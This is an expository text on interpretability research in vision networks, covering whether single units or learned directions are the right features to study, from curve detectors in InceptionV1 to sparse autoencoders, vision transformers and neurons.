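Suppose that a layer represents two features: the strength of a vertical contour, V, and the amount of red, R. The simplest arrangement gives each feature its own unit. Another arrangement mixes them:

unit 1 = 0.8V + 0.6R

unit 2 = 0.8R − 0.6V

| Stimulus | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grey contour (V = 10, R = 0) | 10, 0 | 8, −6 |
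| Red patch (V = 0, R = 10) | 0, 10 | 6, 8 |
| Red contour (V = 10, R = 10) | 10, 10 | 14, 2 |

The mixed units are a rotation of the separate ones, so they lose no information and leave the distance between any two stimuli unchanged. A later layer can recover V as 0.8 × unit 1 − 0.6 × unit 2, which gives 11.2 − 1.2 = 10 for the red contour. But every tuning curve is different, because each separate unit responds to only one feature, whereas each mixed unit responds to both contours and redness.

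A direction in a layer is a weighted combination of its units. Each unit is a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues treat directions as the basic features of a network in *Zoom In* (2020), although they find that single units often work well enough.

### The case for units

Rectification acts on each unit separately, so it affects some directions differently from others. If the mixed units are rectified, the grey contour gives 8 and 0. A weaker contour with some red (V = 7, R = 4) gives 8 and −1, which rectification also turns into 8 and 0, so no later layer can distinguish the two images. With separate units for V and R, rectification loses no information, because neither value is ever negative. Rectification therefore favours aligning features with units but does not require it, since a large positive bias would also prevent the loss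 in the mixed units.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether trained networks do this, using photographs in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each feature map, they marked the image regions where its responses were in the strongest 0.5 per cent. They scored the overlap between these regions and the labelled ones by intersection over union, and counted a map as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each meet it if they share 77 pixels.

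Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. This made the individual axes much harder to name, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Yet the rotation hardly affected what the network could do once they had retrained the later layers. Its accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotated units and 51.9 per cent with the original ones.

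This is strong evidence that units are better than arbitrary directions. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, because a random direction in this layer mixes all 256 units, and many other directions might do better. The scores also depend on the list of concepts. People described one unit as a detector of windows, while the procedure labelled it "chequered". Because the method uses only the strongest responses and keeps one label per unit, it can miss other things a unit responds to.

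### Units that respond to unrelated things

The classifier InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They synthesised images to activate this unit and found that eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts appeared separately, with no shared feature that would explain all three.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several. For example, four units can represent six objects if each object activates a different pair:

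| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect cars by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which gives 1 for a car and 0 for any other single object. The code fails when certain objects appear together. For example, a dog and a flower together activate all four units, so the car detector responds even though there is no car. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

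Olah and colleagues found what looks like a real case in InceptionV1. In the layer after its car detector, several units that mainly detect dogs share the car signal. They suggest that this saves units and does little harm, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. If the car signal is shared this way, there is no single unit in the later layer to test for cars, and silencing one of the shared units would also affect dog detection.

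Superposition makes the choice of stimuli more important. Unit 1 in the table responds to cars, dogs and boats, but a researcher who showed it only cars, lamps, flowers and clocks would call it a car detector. Controlled stimuli usually cover a much narrower range than those four categories. Testing a polysemantic unit with a set of bars can show which bars it responds to, but not that it also responds to fur.

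### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to show that particular units each represent one thing. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), they argue that ten units in InceptionV1's layer 3b each detect curves at a certain orientation. They drew artificial curves, varied the orientation and radius, and recorded each unit's response to every combination.

Each unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii but a limited range of orientations, and its response fell off gradually on either side of the peak orientation. The range of orientations was broader for tight curves than for shallow ones, because a tight curve contains more orientations. The best drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average for photographs. This is consistent with Fu's finding that bars drive AlexNet's units weakly, since Fu compared bars with each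 unit's best photographs. Barely visible changes in a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, which gave the map of responses a fine, wispy texture that an experiment with coarse steps would miss.

The units also responded somewhat to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with a suitable orientation. To check, Cammarata and colleagues replaced the curves with angles. A unit responded weakly when either arm of the angle lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms together approximated the curve. As they rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose each time. An angle is a better control than a blank or a random pattern because it removes the curve while keeping much of the rest of the stimulus.

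In a separate test with photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly unit 379 responded to them. Nearly all the images that activated it most strongly contained a curve at its preferred orientation. Weaker responses came from flawed or slightly rotated curves, and the most negative values before rectification came from curves facing another way. Many of the top images were of clocks, so the researchers checked whether the unit was responding to clocks or to curves. They traced its responses back to the previous layer and found that the curves were responsible.

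The evidence is less clear for weak responses, which are far more common. Unit 379 responds in only about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves produced a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. They also weighted each response by how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. They think subtle curves that the labeller missed, or noisy images, explain the rest. This is plausible because tracing the responses revealed faint curves in many of the unlabelled images, but it does not rule out a weak second preference.

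The weights are consistent with the tuning. Olah and colleagues report that each curve detector in 3b takes positive input from simpler curve detectors with similar orientations, positioned along the arc of its preferred curve, and negative input from those with opposing orientations. It connects in turn to units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect of a curve detector. Lehky and Sejnowski had proposed this kind of check on a unit's projective field, meaning its outgoing connections.

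In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a replacement by hand. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one of them set roughly 50,000 weights without looking at the originals, combining oriented filters into lines, and lines into curves. The artificial units responded to the drawn curves much as the real ones do, over a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to colour and texture. The researchers therefore understood how the network could produce this tuning for simple drawings, but not everything that makes the real units work on photographs.

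The combined evidence is much stronger than a tuning curve alone. For example, when tested with drawn curves, unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, apart from some puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

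### Learning the directions

The ten units leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. Units for "double curves" partly fill these gaps. Each of these units responds to curves at two very different orientations, so it might be a case of superposition.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing curves with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite the responses of a layer, x, as a sum of a few directions:

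x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a learned direction, each f says how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than units (eight times as many, in Gorton's case, for layer 3b). Training minimises

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example with six objects, a car gives responses of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Describing this with single units takes two features of strength 1, which costs 2λ. One direction of length 1 that points equally along units 1 and 2 needs a strength of only 1.41, so it costs 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a direction for cars, although no unit detects only cars.

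Gorton trained the autoencoders on responses to ImageNet photographs, then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations between those the known units covered. One double-curve unit split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both.

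The autoencoder also split up a second-layer unit that earlier researchers had been unable to categorise. The resulting features were for luminance gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex striped patterns. One of the gradient features seemed to respond to little besides gradients. Testing the unit with luminance ramps, as a physiologist might, would have shown that it responded to them but would not have separated that response from its others.

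Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It presents examples rather than a systematic count, and it covers only part of layer 3b. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches, and Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. Later experiments showed that many features were spread over several branches, although curve detectors were among the least spread out.

A more basic worry is that the features depend on the autoencoder's settings. When Gorton raised the penalty λ, the leftover double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. Gorton reasonably takes this as a sign that the double-curve feature was an error of the autoencoder, but it also means that the researcher's choice of λ affects which features appear. It is also not hard to fill a gap between two units' preferred orientations. If their tuning curves are broad and overlap,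 their sum can peak at an orientation between them, whether or not the network uses that sum.

### One curve detector or many

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) reran the curve test in *Structuring Sparsity* and reached a different conclusion about what the features are. They trained an autoencoder whose directions come in blocks that switch on or off together. Each single unit and ordinary sparse feature covered a narrow range of orientations, but one block covered every orientation. The block's overall strength showed that a curve was present, and the pattern within it showed the curve's orientation.

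As the curve turned through 360°, the pattern traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, or 89 per cent in total.

A few such waves are enough to produce narrowly tuned units at any orientation. Suppose that a unit adds the first three with equal weights and rectifies the result:

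response = max(0, cos α + cos 2α + cos 3α)

where α is the angle between the curve and the unit's preferred orientation.

| α | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 30° | 0.87 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 60° | 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Changing the weights can move the peak to any orientation, so the same six numbers (a sine and a cosine for each wave) could supply ten curve detectors or a hundred. On this view, the layer has no fixed number of curve detectors. Gorton's extra features would be real in the sense that the layer contains the information, but their number would depend on the method used to find them.

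Enough waves can describe any pattern, so Fel and colleagues compared the block's loop with a null baseline. The block is a more compact description, but a compact description of a layer need not match how the next layer uses it. The later units for circles and spirals take their input from particular curve units through particular weights, even if a researcher describes those curve units as a block. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) takes a middle course, which it calls "a workaround, not a solution", by grouping ordinary sparse features after training to recover continuous properties such as colour and temperature.

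### Gratings, curves and sunlight in transformers

The argument for looking beyond single units is stronger in vision transformers, because the values passed between blocks don't go through a rectification that would give individual units a special status. Many of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore use controlled stimuli to probe learned directions.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that the curve features in a transformer's second layer jointly cover all angles, like the units in InceptionV1. A first-layer feature for L-shaped corners responds only if the corner is not split between patches. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than raw units in every layer. A small set of features also reproduced a transformer's output better than a similarly chosen set of units, with a score of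 94 per cent against 61. This result matters more than the ratings, because a direction can be easy to name without affecting the output. But the units in this comparison appear to be the raw numbers passed between blocks, which are the units least likely to be meaningful.

In their study of gratings, Mohan and colleagues trained the autoencoders on photographs rather than gratings. This was sensible, since directions learned from gratings might look tuned to orientation only because nothing else varied. They also rotated each photograph by a random angle, because ordinary photographs contain more of some orientations than others.

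Two of their measures do not depend on the choice of axes. The first measures whether gratings with similar orientations produce similar patterns of response across the whole layer. Rotating the axes does not change this score, just as it did not change the distances in the first example. The score fell in the deeper layers of most models. The second measures how well a weighted sum of all the responses predicts the orientation, and this sum explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in every layer of every model. Orientation therefore no longer dominated the activity of those deeper layers, but it could still be recovered from it. A researcher who only counted orientation-tuned units might have concluded that the deep layers had lost this information.

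Fel and colleagues applied a similar approach to lighting in DINOv3. They rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun around and above them. The strength of one learned block followed the brightness of the scene consistently across the objects. Rendering extends controlled stimuli well beyond bars, since the researchers could change the light while holding the shape fixed. The block therefore tracks illumination, but the brightness and direction of the light both changed as the sun moved, so separating their effects would take further tests.

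### Neurons as units

A neuron is more plausibly a natural unit than a number in a transformer is, because it is a physical cell that sends its own signals to other cells. It also has a threshold, which acts on its inputs much as rectification acts on a unit's weighted sum. Rotating the axes of a brain area would mean replacing its cells with different ones.

Individual neurons need not each represent one thing. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which clearly tuned neurons, such as simple cells, were relatively uncommon, while neurons with ambiguous tuning carried much of the information needed for a task, especially when researchers analysed them as a group. They also describe an experiment in which animals controlled a device through electrodes in the brain. When the researchers changed how the device translated the recorded neurons' activity into an output, the animals could learn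 the new translation if it relied on joint patterns that these neurons already produced, but not if it required other patterns. This is good evidence that joint patterns constrain what a brain can do and are more than a convenient summary of the recordings.

The standard model of a complex cell already combines the two ideas. Its two striped filters form a block of two directions, and the cell's response depends only on the block's overall strength. A physiologist sees one well-tuned cell, but describing its input in the model takes two directions.

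Mixed codes also make it harder to compare networks with brains. If a brain area and a layer represent the same features on different axes, a search for the best-matching unit will understate how much they have in common. The digital twin of mouse cortex already models each neuron as a direction, since it uses a weighted sum of the features in the shared core.

Finding new directions in a brain is much harder than in a network, because it requires recording many neurons at once over a great many images. Gorton's autoencoders, for example, each trained on 5 billion sets of responses. One workaround is to train a network on neural recordings and look for directions in that network. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) does this with a transformer and tests the learned features with drifting gratings. These features responded to a narrower range of gratings than the transformer's original internal variables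 did. Some narrowing is expected, because the autoencoder's training favors features that are seldom active. The narrower range alone therefore does not show that the features are closer to how the brain divides up the image.
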